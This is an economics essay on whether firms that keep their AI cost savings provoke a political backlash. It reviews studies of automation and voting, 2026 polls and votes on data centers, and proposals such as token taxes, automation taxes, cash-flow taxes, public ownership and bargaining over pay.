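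In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) compared data on where farmers had adopted threshing machines with where riots broke out. Riots were roughly twice as common in parishes with machines. Those parishes may have differed in other ways, so they also used the share of heavy soil in each parish to predict adoption. Heavy soil suits wheat, the crop that the machines threshed best, and unrest could not have changed the soil. The machines still appeared to be an important cause of the riots. However, wheat farming may itself have left laborers poorer in winter, in which case soil could have affected unrest even without the machines.

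Laborers rioted less where they had other work. Machines increased rioting more where enclosure, the conversion of common land into private farms, had already made laborers poorer. A machine presumably saved a farmer about as much in all these places, so lost income explains the pattern better than resentment of farmers' gains. Farmers weren't visibly prospering either, since wheat sold for about half its 1812 price.

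A 2017 version of *Rage Against the Machines* also reported that farmers in riot areas were slower to adopt new technology for decades afterwards, and that patenting slowed there. The summary of the published article leaves these findings out, so they are weaker evidence that riots can hold back a technology.

### Robots, imports and votes

In *Political machinery*, Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) measured how exposed each US local labor market was to industrial robots, based on its industries and how many robots those industries were adding. Support for Donald Trump in 2016 was significantly higher in more exposed places, after allowing for offshoring and trade. They calculate that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have chosen Hillary Clinton if exposure had not increased in the years just before the election.

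Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point, and all three by a total of about 78,000 votes, so even a small effect could have decided them, as could many other factors. In a similar calculation for trade, David Autor, David Dorn and colleagues found that the same three states would have gone to Clinton if imports from China had grown half as much.

*Importing Political Polarization?* (2020) found that congressional districts more exposed to Chinese imports tended to replace moderate representatives. Mostly white districts moved towards conservative Republicans, and districts where minorities were the majority moved towards liberal Democrats.

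Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, measured exposure for individual Europeans. They couldn't simply use a person's current job, because automation might already have pushed that person out of a better one. They therefore estimated which jobs someone with the same characteristics would have held before the robots came:

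exposure = sum over occupations (chance of holding the job × how easily robots can do it) × pace of robot adoption in the country

People more exposed to automation were more likely to support the radical right, even after the researchers controlled for hostility to immigrants, fear of losing status, traditional values and globalization. In an earlier working paper by Anelli and colleagues, people with higher exposure thought their economic situation was worse, were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics, which may help explain their support.

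These findings support the first step of the argument better than the last. The parties that gained mostly campaigned on immigration and national identity, not against robots or their owners. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig suspects that the decline of labor unions partly explains why the reaction took this form, but he and his colleagues had not yet tested this.

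These studies all measure exposure to machines or imports, as a proxy for lost work and lower pay. None of them measures profits or prices. Voters in the exposed places might have reacted the same way even if owners had gained nothing.

In a separate study, Jaravel and Sager found that imports from China made goods much cheaper for US shoppers. Voters in the affected places still turned against moderate politicians, so large price cuts evidently didn't prevent a backlash.

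Lower prices might still have softened the backlash. They reached shoppers across the country, but the voting studies compare one place with another. If lower prices made everyone slightly less angry, those studies would not detect it.

### Do people resent a firm that keeps a saving?

Many Americans expect AI to create wealth but doubt that everyone will benefit. In Just Capital's *The American Public, Investors, and Corporate Leaders Disagree* (2026), 59% of the public expected AI to help economic growth, up from 47% in the fall of 2025. But in a May poll by YouGov (2026) for *The Economist*, majorities of every age group thought it unlikely that AI would bring economic gains for everyone. The overall figure was 64%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

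People also disagree with executives about where the money should go. In the Just Capital survey, 63% of the public wanted companies to reinvest AI profit gains in workers. Corporate leaders' top priorities were research and development (72%) and returns to shareholders (54%). A separate Just Capital poll found that 65% of Americans, including 62% of Republicans, thought everyone should receive a direct financial benefit from the wealth AI companies generate.

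These answers show what people consider fair, but not that high profits made them hostile to AI. Many already believed the economy was unfair, and may distrust any new source of profit for that reason. When Blue Rose Research (2026) surveyed 6,265 people in December 2025, 64% agreed that things in America are "rigged for the elite", as did 41% of Trump voters.

An older experiment tests the resentment more directly. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked Canadians about a small factory that sells tables for $200. In one version, the cost of making a table falls by $20 and the factory keeps its price the same, which about 53% called acceptable and 47% unfair. In another, the cost falls by $40 and the factory cuts its price by $20, which 79% found acceptable.

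The factory kept $20 per table in both versions, so people cared about both how much the owner gained and whether customers got something. This suggests that a visible partial price cut could prevent much of the resentment. But the question told people exactly what the factory had saved, which customers rarely know. And the saving came from cheaper materials. People might have been less forgiving if it had come from laying off carpenters.

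### Rents, groceries and electricity bills

Campaigns over AI and prices have mostly attacked firms for raising prices or charging some customers more than others. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, alleging that it helped them avoid competing. In October 2025 New York became the first state to ban such software for setting rents. Two months later, Consumer Reports and the campaign group Groundwork Collaborative had several hundred volunteers check grocery prices at the same time on Instacart, a delivery service. Some paid up to 23% more than others for the same item. Instacart said it hadn't used personal data to set the prices, and it soon ended its price tests.

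In each case, campaigners could point to a rent or a receipt. They have no such record of a saving that a firm kept, which may be why kept savings haven't led to a comparable campaign.

Electricity bills are the most common grievance about AI and the cost of living. Data centers increase demand for power, and other customers may have to pay for part of the new power plants and lines. According to Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026), 65% of Americans in a March poll opposed an AI data center in their community; 72% cited electricity costs as a reason and 64% cited water use. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that only 12% would back a data center that added $50 to monthly energy costs.

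People who oppose a data center over their power bill object to paying for the AI boom, whether or not the firms that use AI have saved any money. The backlash argument is about a different complaint, that firms keep the savings.

### Data centers in the 2026 elections

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 47 local measures on data centers. The side that wanted restrictions won 46 of them, with about 73% of roughly 260,000 votes, according to *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026). *It was a data center election after all* (Reason, 2026) counts 41 measures, of which opponents of data centers lost two. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% of voters overturned the rezoning of some 546 acres, even though the developer's deal had reportedly collapsed months earlier. The restrictive side averaged 76% of the vote where the ballot mentioned data centers by name and 64% where it didn't.

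Ballot results overstate national opposition because measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organized. Still, CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that large majorities of voters nationally, including most Republicans, opposed a data center in their community. Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important one. In an October NBC poll cited by Reason, just 3% called them the country's most important issue.

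It is harder to tell whether the issue changed who won. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that Democrats took control of Congress and that political groups favoring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) reports that Democrats with hard-line positions on data centers won governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia that Republicans had long held. The advocacy group Climate Power says its exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (*Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, NJTODAY.NEWS, 2026).

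But voters were unhappy with Republicans about many things, prices above all. Reason also notes that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. It attributes this to Republicans having turned against data centers too, so that the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to run such ads.

Lundry calls the vote "an affordability election" in which data centers were the part voters could see. That explanation fits the evidence better than a revolt against AI profits does. Voters in Wilmington could block a building that might raise local power bills, but no ballot measure was about whether law firms should pass on what they save on document review.

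### Jobs, living costs, safety and distrust

In polling by Bentley University and Gallup (2026), the share of Americans who said AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Few firms had saved any money with AI by 2023, so anger at firms for keeping the savings can't explain the 2023 figure. It could have contributed to the latest rise, which coincided with record company profits, but so could worse job prospects for young people, higher power bills and warnings about dangerous AI systems.

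Jobs are probably the most widespread concern. Nearly eight in ten people in the same survey expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade, according to Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds*. Questions with fixed answers can suggest ideas to people, so it helps to have answers in their own words too. In Change Research's *Americans Feel AI’s Impact and Worry About the Future*, about one in five people raised lost work and economic displacement, the most common theme by a wide margin. The pollster counted worries about wealth going to AI's owners under the same theme, and some respondents described layoffs and rising profits as a single problem. A job loss may anger people more when the employer is prospering, but this survey can't show by how much.

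Safety was almost as prominent by the autumn of 2026. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on September 30, found that 73% of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. About 86% wanted independent safety standards even if these slowed development. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted between September 24 and 28, in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. Those who said too fast included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

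People who want AI to slow down may be worried about their jobs, losing control of AI, or both. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten wanted the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control, and *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports nearly the same support for protecting workers. Because respondents could endorse every concern, these results don't show which one worries them most.

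Distrust of technology companies makes all these worries worse. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a May poll by CBS News (2026), 68% said these companies were trying to encourage people to use AI to make tasks easier, but 78% said to replace human workers and 78% said to give the companies more power. Many people won't believe an AI company that promises everyone will benefit. In a survey described in Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollsters Find*, distrust of the claim that AI's productivity would benefit everyone exceeded trust by 20 points.

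Attitudes to AI in general therefore have more to do with fear of job losses than with companies keeping the savings, and the votes on data centers have more to do with power bills. Profits probably add to the anger, mainly by confirming a belief that the gains will go to other people.

### Would faster price cuts reduce the hostility?

Faster price cuts would probably reduce hostility only a little at today's level of savings. Even if the 0.29% productivity gain in Yotzov and colleagues' survey lowered all prices by the same percentage, a family spending $60,000 a year would save $14.50 a month. With prices rising by several percent a year, the family would hardly notice that saving, but it would be much more likely to notice an extra $50 a month on its power bill.

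Larger savings would make a larger difference, and customers would be more likely to connect a price cut with AI if the seller said so. In a survey by Just Capital (2026), the share of executives who planned to pass on gains from AI through lower consumer prices rose from 29% in the spring of 2026 to 40% in the summer. But they may not follow through, and the experience with Chinese imports suggests that lower prices don't satisfy people who have lost their jobs.

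Price cuts could do more by preserving some of those jobs. In the four-firm example, the price fell from 52 to 36 once all the firms had adopted the new method. The table compares this with keeping the old price, again assuming that marginal cost is entirely wages.

| | Before | All adopt, price stays at 52 | All adopt, price falls to 36 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total output | 48 | 48 | 64 |
| Wage bill | 1,920 | 960 | 1,280 |

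Wages fall by half if the firms keep the price up, but only by a third if they cut it, because customers buy more at the lower price. Keeping the savings can therefore increase the losses that seem to matter most politically, even if no voter pays attention to profits. How much a price cut protects wages depends on how much more customers buy. Cheaper tax preparation won't lead people to file many more returns, just as cheaper threshing didn't create much more grain to thresh.

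Faster price cuts can also speed up job losses at competing firms without AI, similar to the losses at French manufacturers whose competitors bought robots. Workers at the firms without AI would then have less time to find other jobs. A government that wanted to reduce hostility to AI would have to help those workers as well as encourage competition.

Where power bills are the main complaint, lower prices for AI-assisted services wouldn't address it. Operators could address it more directly by covering the cost a data center adds to local bills. In Just Capital's summer survey, 73% of corporate leaders supported requiring operators to compensate communities for energy costs. Compensation might win over some opponents, but not those who object to a data center's water use or distrust the company building it.

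## What could move the surplus to consumers and workers sooner?

Competition policy aims to make prices fall sooner, but most proposals for sharing the gains from AI would not. They would collect part of the money after a firm has earned it, make AI more expensive to use, or raise pay.

| Proposal | Where it acts | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| More competition, easier switching | Prices | Firms whose margins fall |
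| Tax on excess profit | Profit | Owners |
| Tax on tokens or automation | The cost of using AI | AI suppliers, AI-using firms and their customers |
| Public or employee ownership | Dividends and share values | Existing shareholders |
| Wage bargaining | Pay | Owners, and customers if prices rise |

The American plans described here are bills and drafts, not laws. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027 will lapse.

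### Competition and easier switching

A firm that fears losing its customers has to share a saving sooner. The best evidence comes from trade. In India, competition from imports lowered prices more than cheaper inputs did. But Finnish hairdressers had plenty of competitors and still kept most of a tax cut for years, so having many sellers doesn't guarantee lower prices.

Some rules already make it easier to switch providers. Since September 2025, the European Union's Data Act has required cloud providers to help customers move to a rival, and it is due to ban switching fees from January 2027. This could lower what firms pay for AI, but their own customers gain only if those firms then cut prices. A similar rule for tax or law firms would require them to hand over a client's records in a form that a competitor's software can read.

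Since January 2026, California has restricted pricing algorithms that competitors share. Such laws may not cover sellers that each use their own program, even though the programs in Calvano and colleagues' simulations kept prices high without sharing anything.

Governments could also try to lower the price of AI. In Athey and Scott Morton's model, a supplier makes up for a cap on one fee by raising another, so a regulator would have to control both. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, find that a monopolist slows the adoption of AI by charging more for it. Competition would increase total output but lower the wages of workers whom AI can replace, so those workers would need some form of compensation.

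### Taxes on tokens, data centers and layoffs

In August 2026 Representative Greg Casar introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which would tax tokens at a rate linked to unemployment. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the money would pay for jobs in fields such as child care, health care and construction.

AI companies define their own tokens, and the same prompt can produce different counts on different models. In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar says the tax would therefore apply to a company's tokens or its AI revenue, whichever is higher. Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act instead taxes "computational processing". Leahey (2026) points out that the Act defines a unit as 10 kilobytes of data. That is about 1,700 words of plain text but only a small part of a photograph, so the number of units may have little to do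 with how much work AI replaces.

A token tax raises marginal cost, so customers pay part of it. In the four-firm example, a tax of 5 per unit would raise the price from 36 to 40 once all the firms had adopted the new method. The tax could help workers by slowing automation and paying for new jobs, but customers would lose some of the surplus. Casar's proposal links the tax to unemployment, which keeps it low while few people are losing jobs, but a recession unrelated to AI would also raise the tax.

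Other plans would tax data centers. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour on the electricity they use, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. Nvidia's operating profit in the quarter to October 2026 alone was about 44 times that amount. Senator Ron Wyden's draft would tax operators' revenue, so even an operator that made a loss would owe it.

Congress could also tax companies that replace workers with AI. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) explains why this is difficult. A law firm may hire fewer junior lawyers without laying anyone off, and a new company that uses AI from the start has no one to lay off. A tax on layoffs would therefore favor new companies, and this might bring prices down sooner without saving many jobs.

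### A model in which firms automate too much

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues that a tax on automation could make both workers and owners better off. When a firm automates, the people who lose their jobs spend less, and most of the lost sales fall on other firms. Each firm ignores those firms' losses when it decides how far to automate.

In the basic model, several identical firms sell in one market. Each has a fixed number of tasks, which either workers or cheaper AI can do. Each further task is harder to hand over to AI than the last. Workers spend part of their income on the industry's product, and those who lose their jobs replace only part of their old pay. For each task that a firm automates, the industry loses

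lost sales = wage × share of lost pay not replaced × share of income spent on the product

The firms divide the industry's sales equally, so each of N firms bears only 1/N of the loss it causes. With k measuring how quickly integration gets harder, each firm automates this share of its tasks:

share automated = (wage − cost of AI − lost sales / N) / k

If the firms decided together, they would subtract the whole of the lost sales instead of dividing it by N.

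Suppose a worker costs $100 per task and AI costs $30. As in the paper's illustration, displaced workers recover 30% of their lost pay, and workers spend half their income on the product. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by $35. The table uses four firms and sets k at 100, so integrating the last task would cost $100.

| | Firms decide together | Each firm decides alone |
|---|---|---|
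| Share of tasks automated | 35% | 61% |
| Gain in profit per task, compared with no automation | $6.13 | $2.68 |
| Workers' income per task, originally $100 | $75.50 | $57.13 |

Both groups do worse when each firm decides alone. If only one firm limits its automation, it gives up the savings and still loses sales because of its rivals' layoffs. More competition makes the problem worse. With very many firms, each would automate 70% of its tasks.

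A tax of $26.25 per automated task, the part of the $35 that falls on rivals, would reduce automation to 35%. If the government returned the revenue to the firms, their profits would rise to the level in the first column. It could instead use the money to retrain workers. Retraining also reduces the excess automation directly, because people who find good jobs keep spending.

A tax on profits wouldn't change how much firms automate. If a firm keeps 70% of its profit, the level of automation that earned the most before tax still earns the most after tax. A universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) also wouldn't change how much firms automate, although it would protect people's living standards.

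The evidence doesn't yet show firms in this trap. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas expect it to appear as falling profits alongside mass layoffs. They acknowledge that displacement hasn't reached the necessary scale, and US profits are at a record high.

The model also leaves out much of what customers gain. In the basic version, output doesn't change, so when spending falls, the price falls and buyers pay less for the same goods. The paper's measures of loss include profits and wages in dollars but not this benefit. The model also has no central bank that could cut interest rates to revive spending, and owners buy none of the industry's product. When they do buy some, the excess automation shrinks but doesn't disappear.

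### A model in which AI is already too expensive

Lehr and Restrepo (2025) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *Price of Intelligence*. In their main model, a single company sells AI that can do a certain kind of work. It charges more than the AI costs to run, so firms use less of it than would be efficient. This markup already protects workers at the expense of consumers, and a tax would raise the price further.

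The company's most profitable price follows a standard rule for monopolists:

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity of demand

An earlier draft, *The Price of Intelligence* (2025), applies the model to 525 US occupations. It assumes that AI costs half as much as the workers it replaces, so work that used to cost $100 costs the monopolist $50 to provide. The monopolist charges about $66 at first. As workers leave the occupation, at an assumed 4% a year, the AI faces less competition and the price approaches $75.

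A government that cared about both total welfare and stable wages, but could control only the supply of AI, would choose a much lower price. It would set about $53.50 for AI that replaces the lowest-paid workers and less than $50.50 for AI that replaces the best-paid. Both prices would eventually fall to $50. Protecting low-paid jobs does little for poor households in the model, partly because many low-paid workers live with people who earn more. The average cashier's household is at the 42nd percentile of income.

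A tax does more harm when the price is already above cost. If AI sells for its cost of $50, a $1 tax deters only uses worth between $50 and $51, so the loss from each is less than $1. If AI sells for $66, the same tax deters uses worth at least $66 that would have cost only $50 to provide, so the loss from each is at least $16.

Lehr and Restrepo acknowledge that this argument weakens when several AI suppliers compete, because the price is closer to cost. They find that protecting workers then becomes a more important reason to limit the use of AI. Restrepo is a member of Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

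### Why the two models disagree

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas treat the cost of AI to firms as given, while in Lehr and Restrepo's model the supplier sets a price above its own cost. Part of the disagreement disappears if both models use the same price. Suppose a supplier charges the four firms $56.25 for AI that costs it $30. The extra $26.25 reduces automation as much as the recommended tax would, but the supplier gets the money. Adding the tax on top of this markup would reduce automation from 35% of tasks to about 9%.

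AI does seem to sell for well above cost. In the earlier rough breakdown of a dollar spent on AI, 38 cents became operating profit for the developer, cloud provider or chip maker. That puts the price about 60% above their combined costs, compared with 32% to 50% in Lehr and Restrepo's model. Model developers face competition, but a token tax would still come on top of Nvidia's margin.

The models also differ on what happens to displaced workers' spending. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas assume that much of it disappears from the market. In Lehr and Restrepo's model, displaced workers move to other occupations and total demand doesn't collapse. The second assumption fits 2026 better because there is little sign so far of job losses across the economy, but a wave of layoffs could change that.

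Lehr and Restrepo also assume that the firms using AI compete fully with each other, so cheaper AI immediately means cheaper goods. That assumption fits the end of the transition period. Until then, firms may keep part of the savings when AI gets cheaper, and a tax would fall partly on their profits. The Italian firms that adopted AI seem to have kept their savings. Neither model includes this delay between cheaper AI and cheaper goods.

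On balance, the case for a substantial automation tax is currently weak. It would be stronger if many displaced workers stayed out of work and competition brought the price of AI close to its cost.

### Can a government tax early profits without deterring investment?

Some AI companies accept the idea of higher taxes. Jackson and Kanik quote two statements to this effect, though neither is a detailed plan. OpenAI suggests that governments rely more on taxes on capital gains or corporate income, or on "targeted measures on sustained AI-driven return". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects "taxes on people like me, and maybe specifically on the AI companies".

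A tax on profits would raise little from the leading developers for now. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable. Most of the money would have to come from companies such as Nvidia and the cloud providers.

The main objection is that early profits pay for risky investment and attract the competitors who later lower prices. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has a one-in-four chance of bringing in $600 million. On average it brings in $150 million, so it is worth trying. If the government takes half the gain from a success and gives nothing back after a failure, the average falls to $87.5 million, which is less than the project costs. Investors would turn it down, even though they would owe the tax only if it succeeded.

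However, a tax that falls only on rents need not have this effect. Suppose the government takes half of what a project brings in but also pays half of its cost at the start, through an immediate deduction or a refund. Investors now put in $50 million and expect $75 million, the same 50% return as before the tax. Economists call this a cash-flow tax. It leaves an ordinary return untaxed, and no one has to calculate what that return is.

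The same design keeps the tax from deterring new firms. In the four-firm example, the fifth firm earned 178 before its fixed cost of 144, which left 34. A 50% tax on the 34 leaves 17, so the firm still enters. But if firms can't deduct the fixed cost, even a 20% tax leaves the fifth firm with 142, which doesn't cover the 144. It stays out, and customers pay 36 instead of 33.3.

US law already contains part of a cash-flow tax, because companies can deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. But the law doesn't pay refunds to start-ups that have no profits to deduct the cost from. Wyden's draft and a bill from Senator Mark Warner would end or restrict the immediate deduction for data centers. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, opposes this and argues that taxing the profits from data centers is a better way to collect gains from AI.

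Wamhoff and colleagues argue that immediate deductions for equipment favor machines over workers. A firm that borrows $500,000 for a machine and repays the loan over ten years can deduct the whole price at once. If it pays an employee the same amount over ten years, it deducts each year's pay that year. This advantage depends on the loan, since a firm that pays cash for a machine deducts the money when it spends it, as it does with wages. Limiting the deduction for interest, which they also recommend, would address the problem more directly than ending immediate deductions.

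A cash-flow tax is harder to apply fairly to investments that companies have already made. A company that bought its chips last year would share its receipts with the government, but the government wouldn't have shared the cost. The tax also wouldn't allow a deduction for effort that no one records as a cost, such as a founder's years of unpaid work. Companies could also move profits abroad.

The usual alternative is to tax profits above a level considered normal. In 2022 the European Union imposed a levy of at least 33% on the part of fossil fuel companies' profits that was more than 20% above their recent average. That method suits an oil company whose profits jump because of a war, but it works badly for AI. A developer's past average may be a loss, and a chip maker's jump in profit may partly be a reward for risks it took years earlier. Successful companies' accounts also leave out what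 investors lost on companies that failed. A tax office could therefore mistake the return on a risky investment for a rent, or let a company pass off a rent as a reward for risk.

In Jackson and Kanik's model of a monopoly supplier, profits at first grow more slowly than the losses of the workers AI replaces, so a profit tax alone can't compensate those workers until profits are large enough. Until then, the government would also have to tax workers who help build AI, whose wages are rising. So far, Nvidia has made enormous profits while there have been few measurable job losses, so money for compensation may be available earlier than the model implies.

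### Public and employee ownership

Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would make the largest AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. Wamhoff and colleagues cite estimates that the fund would start with about $7 trillion. It would pay out 5% of its value each year, or about $1,000 per American. CPA Practice Advisor's *Artificial Intelligence Becomes Ripe Target for Taxes* reports that President Trump also planned to talk with AI companies about federal stakes, but it gives no details of those stakes.

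A household of three would receive $3,000 a year, more than the $1,200 that a household in the poorer half gained from full pass-through in the earlier example. The money could arrive before any prices fell. But fast-growing companies rarely pay out 5% of their value, so the fund would probably have to sell shares to make the payments. The fund's value also depends on what investors expect AI companies to earn, so it would shrink if those profits didn't appear.

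A one-time tax can't discourage investments that companies have already made. But investors may expect another and so demand a higher return on new projects. Public ownership could also weaken competition policy, since a government that owned half of the largest AI suppliers would lose money when their prices fell.

With employee ownership, workers would get part of their firm's savings without waiting for a raise. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that employee ownership also makes firms automate slightly less, because workers spend part of their share of the profit on the industry's product. In the example above, giving workers half of all profits would lower automation from 61% to 59% of tasks, and giving them all the profits would lower it only to 56%. No firm in the model shares its profits voluntarily, so a law would have to require it. Workers who lose their jobs would benefit only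 if they kept their shares.

### Bargaining over pay

Unions can claim part of a saving before prices fall if their members can stop production, as Ford's workers could. US dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts went on strike in October 2024. The contract they ratified in February 2025 raised pay by about 62% over six years and limited automation at the ports. Shipping companies had made very large profits during the pandemic, so the raise probably included a share of rents, though not of savings from AI.

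The dockworkers were unusually hard to replace. A tax preparer whose clients can file with software a few weeks later has much less bargaining power, and staff whose jobs AI makes unnecessary have the least. Higher pay also makes automation more profitable, as it did with the handloom weavers, so the limits on automation may matter as much to the dockworkers as the raise.

A union could ask for severance pay instead. If a firm in Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model had to pay $20 for each task it automated, its saving would fall from $70 to $50. Displaced workers would spend half of the $20 on the industry's product, so lost sales would fall from $35 to $25. The four firms would then automate about 44% of their tasks instead of 61%.

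A single firm that agreed to such terms would have higher costs than its competitors. An industry-wide agreement would avoid this, and in countries such as Denmark, where many wages already depend on collective agreements, unions and employers could negotiate one without a new law. They would still have to define an automated task, which is as hard for a union as for a tax office. A simpler contract could set a minimum payment for every layoff, whatever the cause, but it would not help young people whom firms never hire.
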